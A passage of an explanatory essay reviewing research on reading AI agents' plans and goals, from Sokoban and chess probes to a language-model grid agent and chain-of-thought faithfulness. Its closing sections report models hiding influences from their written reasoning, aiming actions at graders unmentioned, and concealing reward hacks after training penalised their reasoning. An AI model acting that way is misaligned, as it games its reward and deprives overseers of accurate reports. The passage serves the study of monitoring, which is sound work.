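For the answer "left", P is the share of the probe's "left" predictions that were correct, and R is the share of the true "left" squares that the probe labeled "left". A perfect probe scores 1 for every answer. A probe that always predicts "never" scores close to 1 for that answer and 0 for the other four, which averages about 0.2. The table gives the average over the five answers, using activations from the network's second layer.

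| What the probe received | Agent's direction | Box's direction |
|---|---|---|
| The board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The board, 3 by 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Activations, 3 by 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The first row is a weak test, since nobody could guess a box's route from a single square of the board. The second row is fairer, and the gap is still wide. Including the neighbouring squares greatly improves predictions from the board but barely improves those from the activations, so the network seems to keep the information about each square at that square.

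Researchers can fit these probes to an agent that has already finished training, whereas they have to collect outcome records while the agent is learning.

### Plans that change before the agent moves

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes contained mistakes, such as a missing arrow. The routes for boxes had fewer mistakes than those for the agent's movements.

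The arrows also changed from tick to tick. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the first plan sent two boxes to the same target, and the network later redirected one of them. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans predicted its later actions steadily better.

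They also built levels with a trap. The agent starts beside a box, and just beyond the box is a target at the entrance to a corridor. Another box and target are at the far end, so pushing the first box onto its target straight away blocks the way to them. With a corridor 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time steps. It needed two extra steps to do this with a corridor of 10 squares, and three with a corridor of 14. This is what we would expect if the network extends a route backwards from the far end, a little at a time, and avoids the trap only once the route reaches the entrance.

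### Making the agent take the longer route

Even a good probe doesn't show that the network uses the decoded information to choose its moves. The DRC network, like the CoinRun agent, has a critic. The probes would score just as well if the network computed box routes only for the critic's estimate and chose its moves in some other way.

To find out, Bush and colleagues changed the activations and watched what the agent did. They added the probe's own weights for answer k to the activations at a chosen square:

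g′ = g + w_k.

This raises the probe's score for k by w_k · w_k, which is always positive. But the agent's behaviour will change to match only if the network uses the same information as the probe.

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In half of the levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box. The researchers added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with random weights of about the same size.

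| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the decoded routes help determine what the agent does. However, the random weights worked more often than one might expect, and their success varied greatly between sets. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route sometimes steers the agent away from it. Blocking the short route did matter, because the changes worked less well without the "never" weights, especially for the agent's own path.

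A further experiment makes it less likely that the earlier edits lengthened the agent's routes merely by damaging the network. In 200 levels with the blocked-corridor trap, the agent always failed unless it had extra time. Adding the weights for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, enabled it to solve levels without the extra time. Depending on the layer, some of these edits worked no better than random ones, but damage is a poor explanation for those that worked better. Editing an activation to redirect the maze agent provided the same kind of evidence, but that edit changed where the cheese seemed to be, while these changed the route.

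### Levels unlike those in training

Bush and colleagues also drew the plans for levels that differed from those in training. With five or six boxes instead of four, the arrows still connected boxes to targets. When they added a wall across a planned route after the level had started, the network found a way round in all five examples they show.

When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the plan switched to that route in three of five examples and stayed the same in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones. Someone who took Dennett's intentional stance would expect the agent to use the shortcut, because a rational player would. In the two examples where the plan stayed the same, a display of the decoded plan would show the old route, and would predict the agent's moves better if the agent followed that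 route.

Some levels had boxes, targets and walls but no agent to push the boxes. The network still produced routes from boxes to targets, though in some of these levels the routes later faded. The routes support the idea that the network searches for ways to connect boxes to targets whenever both are present. They also mean that a display could show a complete plan that no agent was going to carry out.

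All these levels were hand-made, so they show that the network can replan but not how often it does, which an operator would want to know.

### Harder levels and a pacing agent

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a separate group (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) trained its own DRC network and tested similar probes on a standard set of hard levels. The box probe correctly predicted more than 90% of box movements even 50 steps ahead, which would give an operator very useful warning.

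Their results for changing the agent's behaviour were weaker. When they used the box probe to alter single steps of the plan, the agent's action changed as intended in 49.3% of cases. The agent often would not push a box to where it would get stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%. The probe of the agent's own direction predicted quite well, with an F1 of 0.72, but the corresponding success rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

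These figures are lower than the 90% or more in the table above, but the tests were different. Bush and colleagues blocked one good route and offered another, in levels they designed for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues asked for a change at an arbitrary moment, when the alternative might be pointless. Still, an operator should trust the arrows for boxes more than the arrows for the agent.

The decoded plan can also explain behaviour that looks aimless. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan was worse than usual at the start of a circle, with an F1 of 51% compared with 68% at similar moments elsewhere, and that it improved about 60% faster while the agent was circling. Forcing the agent to stand still for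 six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When they trained other agents that lost less reward by waiting than by walking, these agents replaced many of their circles with waiting. So the agent seems to pace to gain time for planning. A policy graph built from its movements would have shown no intention for these steps, or a misleading one.

### How the network builds a route

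The group's next paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), examined the network's 96 channels without using probes. Each channel holds one number for every square. The paper found that 59 of the channels record planned movements. If a channel for "right" has a high value at some square, a box or the agent will move right from there. Clearing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

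Because the plan is written so plainly, they could also work out from the network's weights how it builds one:

1. The network places the first pieces of a route next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Other weights extend each piece by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour going straight on over turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
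4. Where two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Bush and colleagues had inferred something like the first three steps from their drawings. The fourth step is important to the question of whether the network chooses between plans. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network didn't compare plans. The later paper shows a competition, but at individual squares rather than between whole plans that each have a score.

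The agent prefers short routes, which makes sense because each step lowers its reward by 0.1. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the network don't reflect a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first. They used this finding to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Cummins described a similar case in his chess program, which brought its queen out early because of the order in which it considered its pieces. A display that read "prefers short routes" would usually predict the agent correctly, but the display's designers couldn't have copied that preference from anywhere in the network.

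The channels also gave more control over behaviour than the probes did. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement altered its action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe gives weight to any activation that helps it predict, including some that only correlate with the plan. The 53.2% may be an underestimate, because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and these channels matter only when it isn't.

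### Agents with and without an explicit plan

It took several research projects to learn to read the DRC network. An agent built to plan is easier, because its plan is already laid out as a sequence of moves. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much difference this makes. They trained four types of agent to play Sokoban, for 25 million moves each:

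- MuZero, which searches a learned world model with a hand-written algorithm
- Thinker, which also has a learned world model but learns for itself how to use it
- DRC
- IMPALA, an ordinary network that doesn't behave as if it plans

For each agent, they then trained a second neural network to predict its next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. The predictor always received the board and the agent's current action, and in some tests it also received information from inside the agent. For MuZero, this was the line of play its search had visited most. For DRC and IMPALA, it was the network's activations.

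After training on 50,000 recorded moves, the predictor correctly predicted MuZero's behavior 40% of the time from the board alone and 87% when also given the plan. Thinker's plans helped about as much. Perfect accuracy could not be expected because MuZero searches again before every move and may change its plan.

Using activations improved predictions only moderately for DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain a plan, or may just describe the board in a way that is easier to learn from. The second explanation is a serious possibility because predictions also improved for IMPALA, which is not thought to plan. The comparison also slightly disadvantages DRC, because the agent that Bush and colleagues studied had ten times as much training, and their probes predicted facts about squares, whereas this predictor had to produce the next five actions in order.

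An operator may care more about whether a particular event will happen than about the agent's exact actions. Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within the next five steps. Explicit plans again made the predictions much better, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help, probably because a network doesn't need to represent something that never affects its reward. MuZero and Thinker did represent the blue square, because their world models had been trained to predict everything on the board. If a warehouse robot's reward never depended on wet paint, its activations might not help predict whether it will drive through some.

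Another way to predict an agent without a plan is to run a copy of it in a simulator. Chung and colleagues trained a separate world model alongside DRC and IMPALA, let the agent act in it for five steps and gave the result to the predictor. Predictions of both actions and the blue square were better than those made from the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the world model was an almost perfect copy of the game.

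They then made the world model worse in three ways. They used a much smaller one, made the game randomly ignore a quarter of the agent's actions, and showed the agent in slightly the wrong place. Action predictions generally suffered less when they came from an explicit plan than from a simulation. A planner can choose sensible moves from a rough picture of the future, but an agent in a bad simulation sees boards unlike any it met in training and may behave oddly. Results for the blue square were mixed, because a bad world model often gets the square itself wrong.

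So in a simple, well-understood environment, simulation is probably the best choice for an operator who only needs a forecast. It is much less promising for a car, because the simulator would have to produce realistic camera images. All these results come from one game, with forecasts only five steps ahead.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban suits the DRC network unusually well because both are grids in which neighbouring squares interact. Chess is a harder test. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone. The network processes each position once and gives a probability for each legal move, so any look-ahead has to happen inside its 15 layers.

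The dataset contains about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. Each has one winning line, which includes at least Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's next move. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and a rook moves to the square h4 and gives checkmate. The activations for h4 should be important if Leela looks ahead, but shouldn't matter much if it only recognises promising first moves.

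To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on the original position while replacing the activations for one square with those from the changed position. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square where the next move would land, the natural logarithm of the odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average. If that move had started with a probability of 50%, it would have dropped to

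e^−1.88 / (1 + e^−1.88) ≈ 13%.

For the most important of the unrelated squares, the average fall was 0.55, which would leave the probability at about 37%.

They also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted Leela's next move after the reply with 92% accuracy.

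Together these results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in such puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although this depends heavily on the position. But Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solved, so the line they decoded always began with the move Leela preferred.

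In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) took the activations after each layer and passed them to the network's final stage, which shows what move Leela would choose if it stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, stopping at a middle layer would have produced the winning move, but the full network played something else. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

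Look-ahead worked normally in the forgotten puzzles. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results, and a probe could still read off the later moves. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead. The late layers appear to favour safe play. When the researchers shifted the activations away from this preference, Leela found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles it had forgotten.

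Leela has a separate output that estimates its chances of winning. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move Leela chose. So a display could have shown the sacrifice as Leela's plan, supported by two sources inside the network, and Leela would then have made a quiet move elsewhere. In the terms used for people, the network had found a good option without settling on it.

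### What an arrow on the screen would mean

Suppose an operator's screen showed the Sokoban board with an arrow pointing right from one of the boxes. The arrow would mean that the activations for that square resemble those that came before a push to the right in the recorded levels. The interventions also justify saying that these activations are part of the reason the agent will push the box that way. A policy graph can't support that claim because it is built only from recorded behaviour.

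The arrow looks the same whether the agent is delivering a box to a target or moving it out of the way, so the operator has to follow the whole route to learn the purpose of a push. Each square also shows at most one arrow, for the next push. If two boxes are going to cross the same square in different directions, the network stores both movements, in separate short-term and long-term channels, but the screen would show only the first.

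It is also unclear how committed the agent is to its plans. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on their agent, it usually formed a better one and followed it, which suggests that it gives up plans easily. But the agent that Bush and colleagues studied kept its old plan in two of the five levels where a shortcut opened, which suggests the opposite. Plans certainly change a lot in the first few steps of a level, so a designer could draw arrows as dashed lines until they had stayed the same for a while, much as the SAT displays did for routes that were still proposals.

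These results also depend on researchers having guessed the right concepts. Bush and colleagues tested another natural guess, that the network stores a list of its next actions, such as "left, left, up, right". Probes for the actions one to ten steps ahead had 64 times as many weights as the probes that worked, but did only slightly better than probes given the board. A team that had tested only this guess might have reported that the agent didn't plan.

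The square-by-square guess worked partly because the network has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of the same two concepts in other Sokoban-playing networks, including DRC networks of other sizes and a more ordinary type of network, and they have preliminary results from a version of Pac-Man. They point out that many networks probably don't store information by location, and some may store it in a form linear probes can't read. For the game Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, they suggest probing for the bricks the agent plans to remove with its next ten hits. A car's designer might probe for the lane the car will be in five seconds later. If that probe failed, the designer wouldn't know whether the car had no plan, had one in a form the probe couldn't read, or was planning in terms of something nobody had thought to look for.

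## A language model finding its way through a grid

A language model can receive its goal in writing, but a display that copied the goal from the instructions could be wrong or incomplete, because the model may ignore its instructions or pursue something else as well. An autopilot's panel can copy the selected altitude because the autopilot always uses the altitude it stores. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model a written goal and used both its moves and its activations to investigate whether it was pursuing that goal.

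The model was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. It moved around a square grid drawn in text, with letters for the agent and the goal and other symbols for walls and open squares. The prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, included an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At every step, the model received the whole grid, wrote out some reasoning and chose to move up, down, left or right.

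### Moves in the grid

The researchers generated 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and ran the model ten times on each. Some grids had no inner walls and others were full mazes. The model chose a best move 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time in the largest. Its accuracy was 100% without inner walls and 66.6% in mazes. An agent that was trying to reach the goal but had limited ability would behave like this.

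Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is only moderate evidence that the model treats all directions alike. If it were better at finding routes to the right, rotation would help in some grids and hurt in others, and the effects could cancel out.

The researchers also tried grids in which a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. They then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it collected the key in 17% of them. Only about 3% of its moves were suboptimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. However, a suboptimal move chosen at random would often go towards the key too.

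A third kind of grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the roughly 50% we would expect if it had no preference. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about 100 runs of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance.

### What goal to ascribe

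In the grids with no door, "reach the goal" describes almost everything the model did, but it doesn't explain the detours to get a key. "Get the key, then reach the goal" would have been wrong in 83% of those runs. The best short description is probably that the model was heading for the goal and sometimes detoured for a key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt may conflict with associations the model learned in training, since collecting keys usually means progress in games. The prompt for these grids also explained how keys and doors work, and emphasized that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. This may also have led the model to conclude wrongly that it needed the key. In that case, the model had only one goal and a mistaken belief about how to achieve it.

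Ward and colleagues' test for intention could help explain the model's detours. The prompt has a line for whether the model is carrying a key, so the researchers could set this to "yes" from the start. If the detours stopped, we could conclude that the model had been trying to get a key. To learn whether getting the key was an end in itself, they could add to the prompt that there are no doors.

### A map read from the activations

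Mistaken beliefs about the grid could also explain many of the wrong moves. To look for such beliefs, Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began its reasoning. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or lay outside the grid. They applied the probe to every square to produce a map of the grid.

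The maps were about 70% to 75% accurate. They often marked several neighbouring squares as the agent or the goal, and they showed walls poorly. The most likely squares for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true positions, even in the largest grids.

Suppose the goal is two squares to the right of the agent, with nothing in the way, and the model goes up. If the decoded map puts the goal directly above the agent, going up is the best move on that map. The model may therefore be pursuing the goal but representing its location incorrectly, even though the move alone might suggest that it isn't pursuing the goal.

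This fits a common philosophical account of desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, on which wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. For example, someone who walks to an empty fridge for milk still wants milk, because the walk would tend to get them milk if they were right that the fridge had some.

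On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 37.4% in mazes to 88.4% in grids with few walls. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the model's failures.

If observers could attribute any belief to an agent, they could explain away any move it made. The researchers avoided this problem by training the probe on the contents of the squares, without using the model's moves. The match between the moves and the maps is therefore some evidence for their explanation.

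### Errors in the map

Because the probe was trained to reproduce the real grid, a wrong map can mean either that the network represents the grid incorrectly or that the probe misreads the network. The second possibility is serious here because a simple linear probe, the kind that worked on the Sokoban network, correctly identified only 39.1% of squares in 11 by 11 grids. A probe with an extra layer reached 75.7%, but a more flexible probe may compute part of the map itself instead of reading it from the network.

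Arghal and colleagues also report that 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real grid in 7 by 7 grids, and 61.1% in 15 by 15 grids. We can combine these figures with the others to sort all the moves by whether they were right in the real grid and on the map. In the smallest grids, for example, 2.7% of moves were wrong in the real grid and 48.3% of those were right on the map, so about 1.3% of all moves (0.027 × 0.483) were right only on the map.

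| Where the move was a best move | 7 by 7 grids | 15 by 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| In the real grid and on the map | 89% | 66% |
| Only in the real grid | 9% | 13% |
| Only on the map | 1% | 13% |
| In neither | 1% | 8% |

In small grids, when a move could be explained by only the real grid or only the probe's map, it was usually the real grid, so most of the errors in those maps probably came from the probe. In large grids the two did equally well, so the model's beliefs may be mistaken more often there. Averaged over all sizes, the real grid still predicted the moves better than the map did (about 87% versus 82.5%).

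The researchers think this is because choosing a single square for the agent and for the goal hides the network's uncertainty. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates gives a move more chances to count as right, so this result is weak support for their explanation.

Some moves that are wrong in the actual grid would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. If the goal is up and to the right in an open grid, both "up" and "right" are best moves, so many errors would count as correct even on a map with the goal in a random place. In a maze there is usually only one best move, which may partly explain why the maps accounted for the most errors in grids with few walls. One could test this by repeating the calculation with maps decoded from other grids and seeing how far the 57.9% falls.

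The model also reasons after the researchers decode the map and before it acts. The grid stays in the prompt, so the network can process it again while reasoning. Maps decoded after this reasoning were less accurate, at about 60% compared with 75% before.

### Decoding the next moves

Arghal and colleagues trained another probe to predict the model's next ten actions at once. It got the next action right 66.5% of the time using activations from the end of the reasoning, and 41.5% using activations from before the reasoning. It got the first five actions all right at most 7.3% of the time, using the earlier activations. Random guessing would get one action right 25% of the time and all five right about 0.1% of the time.

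The five-action result is less impressive than the comparison with random guessing suggests. A probe that decoded only the rough direction of the goal could sometimes be correct by predicting "right" five times in a row. An operator would also get little use from a forecast that is wrong more than nine times in ten, and the Sokoban probes gave far better warning.

An easier way to predict the next action is also available, which is to interrupt the same model's reasoning and make it choose a move immediately. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this at many points in the reasoning in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. By the end of the reasoning, the forced choice always matched the move the model went on to make, and it typically stopped changing about halfway through. They call this point "action commitment", but it applies only to a single step, and an operator watching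 live wouldn't know that the choice had changed for the last time.

### Edits that changed nothing

To test whether the network uses the information the probes decode, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common. They ran the model on one grid while copying in activations from the other, both at the grid squares in the prompt and at the places where they had decoded the maps and plans. None of the 456 single-layer changes altered the model's action.

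Changing all the layers at once did change the action, but only when applied at the grid squares or just before the answer. This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because replacing everything the network has computed about the grid squares is much like giving it a different grid.

Information can be readable in one part of the network without that part determining the action. The network may hold copies of the goal's position in many layers and at many points in the text, so if one copy is changed, the network can still use the others to choose the same action. Or it may use the information only for something else, which is the possibility the Sokoban edits were meant to test.

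The best way to read information can also differ from the best way to change it, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains. Suppose s is +1 when the goal is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, and two activations are

h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n,

where n is unrelated noise. A perfect probe subtracts the second from the first, because h₁ − h₂ = s, so its weights are 1 and −1. But when the goal moves from left to right, only h₁ changes. Someone who added the probe's weights to the activations would also change h₂, which has nothing to do with the goal. The method worked well in Sokoban, but it needn't work elsewhere. In a medical language model, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between how confident a probe was about a case and how much steering helped with it.

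Okcu and colleagues had similar difficulty with GPT-OSS-20B. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Changing the text of the reasoning worked far better. When the model was fairly undecided, adding a sentence that called its second choice correct always made that choice its preferred move. Edits to the activations can fail for many reasons, so these failures don't prove that the network ignores the decoded map. But without a successful edit to the activations, the evidence that the map guides the model is only correlational.

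### Knowing about a wall and walking into it

Some mistakes don't seem to come from false beliefs. Okcu and colleagues examined three decisions in which the model walked into a wall. When they asked it separately about the same grid, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The model may not have used this information when it chose its move, but "it thought the way was open" would still be a poor explanation of these moves. Three cases are too few to show how common the problem is.

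They also tried to measure how well the model acts on its beliefs. Their "belief-action gap" is the expected value of the best action minus that of the action taken, both calculated from the decoded belief. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, and a probe gives an 80% chance that the goal is just to the agent's right and a 20% chance just to the left. Going right is then worth 0.8 and going left 0.2, so an agent that goes left has a gap of 0.6.

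The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, which suggests that reasoning helps the model act on its beliefs. But the decoded beliefs also became vaguer, which alone tends to shrink the gap, because no action is much better than another if the goal could be anywhere. The researchers also had to infer how much the model values each position, and the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of its moves in positions not used for fitting.

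### Allowing for what a model can do

A model that makes mistakes in a maze may be doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's results with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. If R is the average result, their score is

(R_actual − R_random) / (R_full use − R_random).

A model that fully uses its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

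In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. To test how accurately it measures, the researchers first ask it only to estimate a block's height. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks with the highest estimated heights. The score is the model's improvement over random towers divided by the simulated agent's improvement, so it doesn't depend on the height of the best possible tower. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated agent's 17 cm and the model's 16.5 cm, the score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

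Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, and most scored below 1 on some tasks. All eight took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without them. A prompt telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

Adjusting for ability is a fairer way to judge an agent than counting mistakes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they accept that this adjustment could in theory handle some of their awkward cases, such as a stone said to crave cheese. A stone can't do better or worse than chance, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, and the stone gets no score.

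But the score depends on breaking a task into parts and on the model trying harder at the parts than at the whole. It also measures commitment only to the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers might stop measuring to keep its answer short, and the score would show only that it was not fully committed to the tower.

For the grid, the parts might be finding the agent and the goal, checking which moves are blocked and choosing a route. Okcu and colleagues tested the second part in 33 situations selected for studying failures, and the model answered 93.9% of questions about neighbouring walls correctly. Since it can usually recognise a wall, it should lose some credit for walking into one. Its full ability to find routes is less clear, because Arghal and colleagues set its reasoning effort to "low". Otherwise, it didn't finish reasoning on large or crowded grids.

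### A log of beliefs and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes thought logging, in which a second system would inspect an AI system as it runs and list its most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes. In his chess example, the log shows the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A better version would also show which entries were reasons for which others, and what mechanisms inside the system were responsible.

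Such a log has to record whole propositions and the system's attitude to each. An operator learns very little from finding the concept "earthquake" in a network. The network might represent that an earthquake has happened or that one hasn't, and it matters a great deal whether the system believes there has been an earthquake or is trying to cause one. Like Dennett, Chalmers grants even a thermostat goals and beliefs in a thin sense that doesn't require a mind.

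He notes that theories of what an internal state represents usually appeal to the information it carries, to how the system uses it, or to both. The grid maps meet the information condition fairly well, but the failed edits leave it unclear whether the model uses the maps. The table compares some entries that an operator might want with the evidence from the grid study.

| Entry in the log | Evidence in the grid study |
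|---|---|
| Goal: reach the goal square | The prompt, and moves that mostly fit it |
| Belief: the goal is in row 3, column 5 | A decoded map, often wrong by a square or so |
| Goal: get the key | Detours towards the key, but nothing decoded |
| Next action: go right | A probe that is right about two times in three after reasoning |
| Reason: going right because the goal is there | A match between moves and maps, but no single-layer edit that changed a move |

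The first entry is less secure than it looks because the probe's label "goal" means only that a square contains the letter G. The network could represent this without having the goal of reaching that square. Chalmers points out that probes work for states resembling beliefs because researchers can train them on known facts. Researchers have no similar list of a system's true goals to train on.

Like the policy graphs, the probe could identify only what its designers had listed, and the useless key wasn't on the list. Even if keys had been listed, the probe would show only where the model represents the key, not whether the key is one of the model's goals. Chalmers sees some promise in methods that find a network's concepts without a list, but these methods don't yet combine the concepts into propositions or reliably show which ones are goals.

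Researchers could start looking for goals by changing the instructions while keeping the grid the same. They could tell the model to reach the key, or to stay as far from G as possible. The existing probe should still mark the same square as the goal, whatever the instructions. A better probe would track whichever square the model had been told to reach, and editing the representation it found should change where the model goes. The researchers could then try this probe on the grids with a useless key, to see whether it detects "get the key" before the model turns off its route.

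## Language-model agents that state their own aims

Many language models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A coding agent might write "the test fails because the date is in the wrong format, so I'll fix the function that reads dates" and then edit that function. This text gives an aim, a reason and a next step, which is most of what a display should show under levels 1 and 2 of the SAT model. People can read it without training a probe or building a policy graph. The agent also writes it without help, whereas Chalmers's thought log would need a second system to inspect the agent.

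Developers have used the raw reasoning of Google's Gemini models to find out where a wrong answer went astray. When Google stopped showing it to them, some called the change a "massive regression", VentureBeat reported. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that developers instead receive an encrypted record with each step of reasoning, which they can't read, and sometimes a readable summary. Someone who reads the summary has to trust that it matches the reasoning, and that the reasoning matches whatever made the model act.

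### What faithful reasoning would require

The altitude on an autopilot's panel is reliable because the controller uses that number. Written reasoning has a similar advantage because a model's earlier text is part of the input for what it produces next, and so can affect what it does. In the grid experiments, adding a sentence that endorsed the model's second choice could change its move.

An agent's written reasoning can affect its action without fully explaining it. The reasoning reveals the agent's intentions only if the stated aim helps determine what the agent does and the reasoning omits nothing else that made an important difference. For example, a coding agent might write "I'll use a loop because it's easier to read" when it would have chosen something else without a comment in the file suggesting that loops score well. An operator who believed the stated reason would wrongly predict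 that the agent would still use a loop if the comment were deleted.

Researchers can test for omissions in a model's stated reasoning without looking inside the network. They add something to the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning mentions what they added.

### Influences that models leave out

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes one such test. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer, such as the answer a person had given. The hint often made a model switch to the suggested answer, but the model acknowledged relying on it in its reasoning in only 20–30% of cases. In the other cases, an operator would have read an argument for the answer that didn't mention the hint.

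More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training. They tested whether a model takes its grader, the automated process that scores its work, into account. Two of these versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of runs, but reasoned about the grader in writing in only 30–32%. So in at least 7% of runs, the model aimed its actions at the grader without mentioning it. The true share could be much higher, because in some runs the model may have mentioned the grader and then done something else.

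Højmark and colleagues also cite system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used a monitor that reads the network's activations and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. For Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the network represents environments differently when they are easier to exploit for reward. When Anthropic steered the activations against the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. Like the successful edits to the Sokoban network, this steering result is better evidence than a probe alone that the unwritten information affects behaviour.

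When a model leaves out something that influenced its answer, the omission alone is weak evidence of an attempt to deceive, though some researchers interpret it that way and it is possible. Training mostly rewards good answers, and a model can learn to give them without learning to list everything that influenced it.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also make omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model.

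*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The table shows what this would mean for a model that started with 1,000 hacks, assuming that the number of hacks also grew by 26%.

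| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the reasoning mentioned | 888 | 801 |
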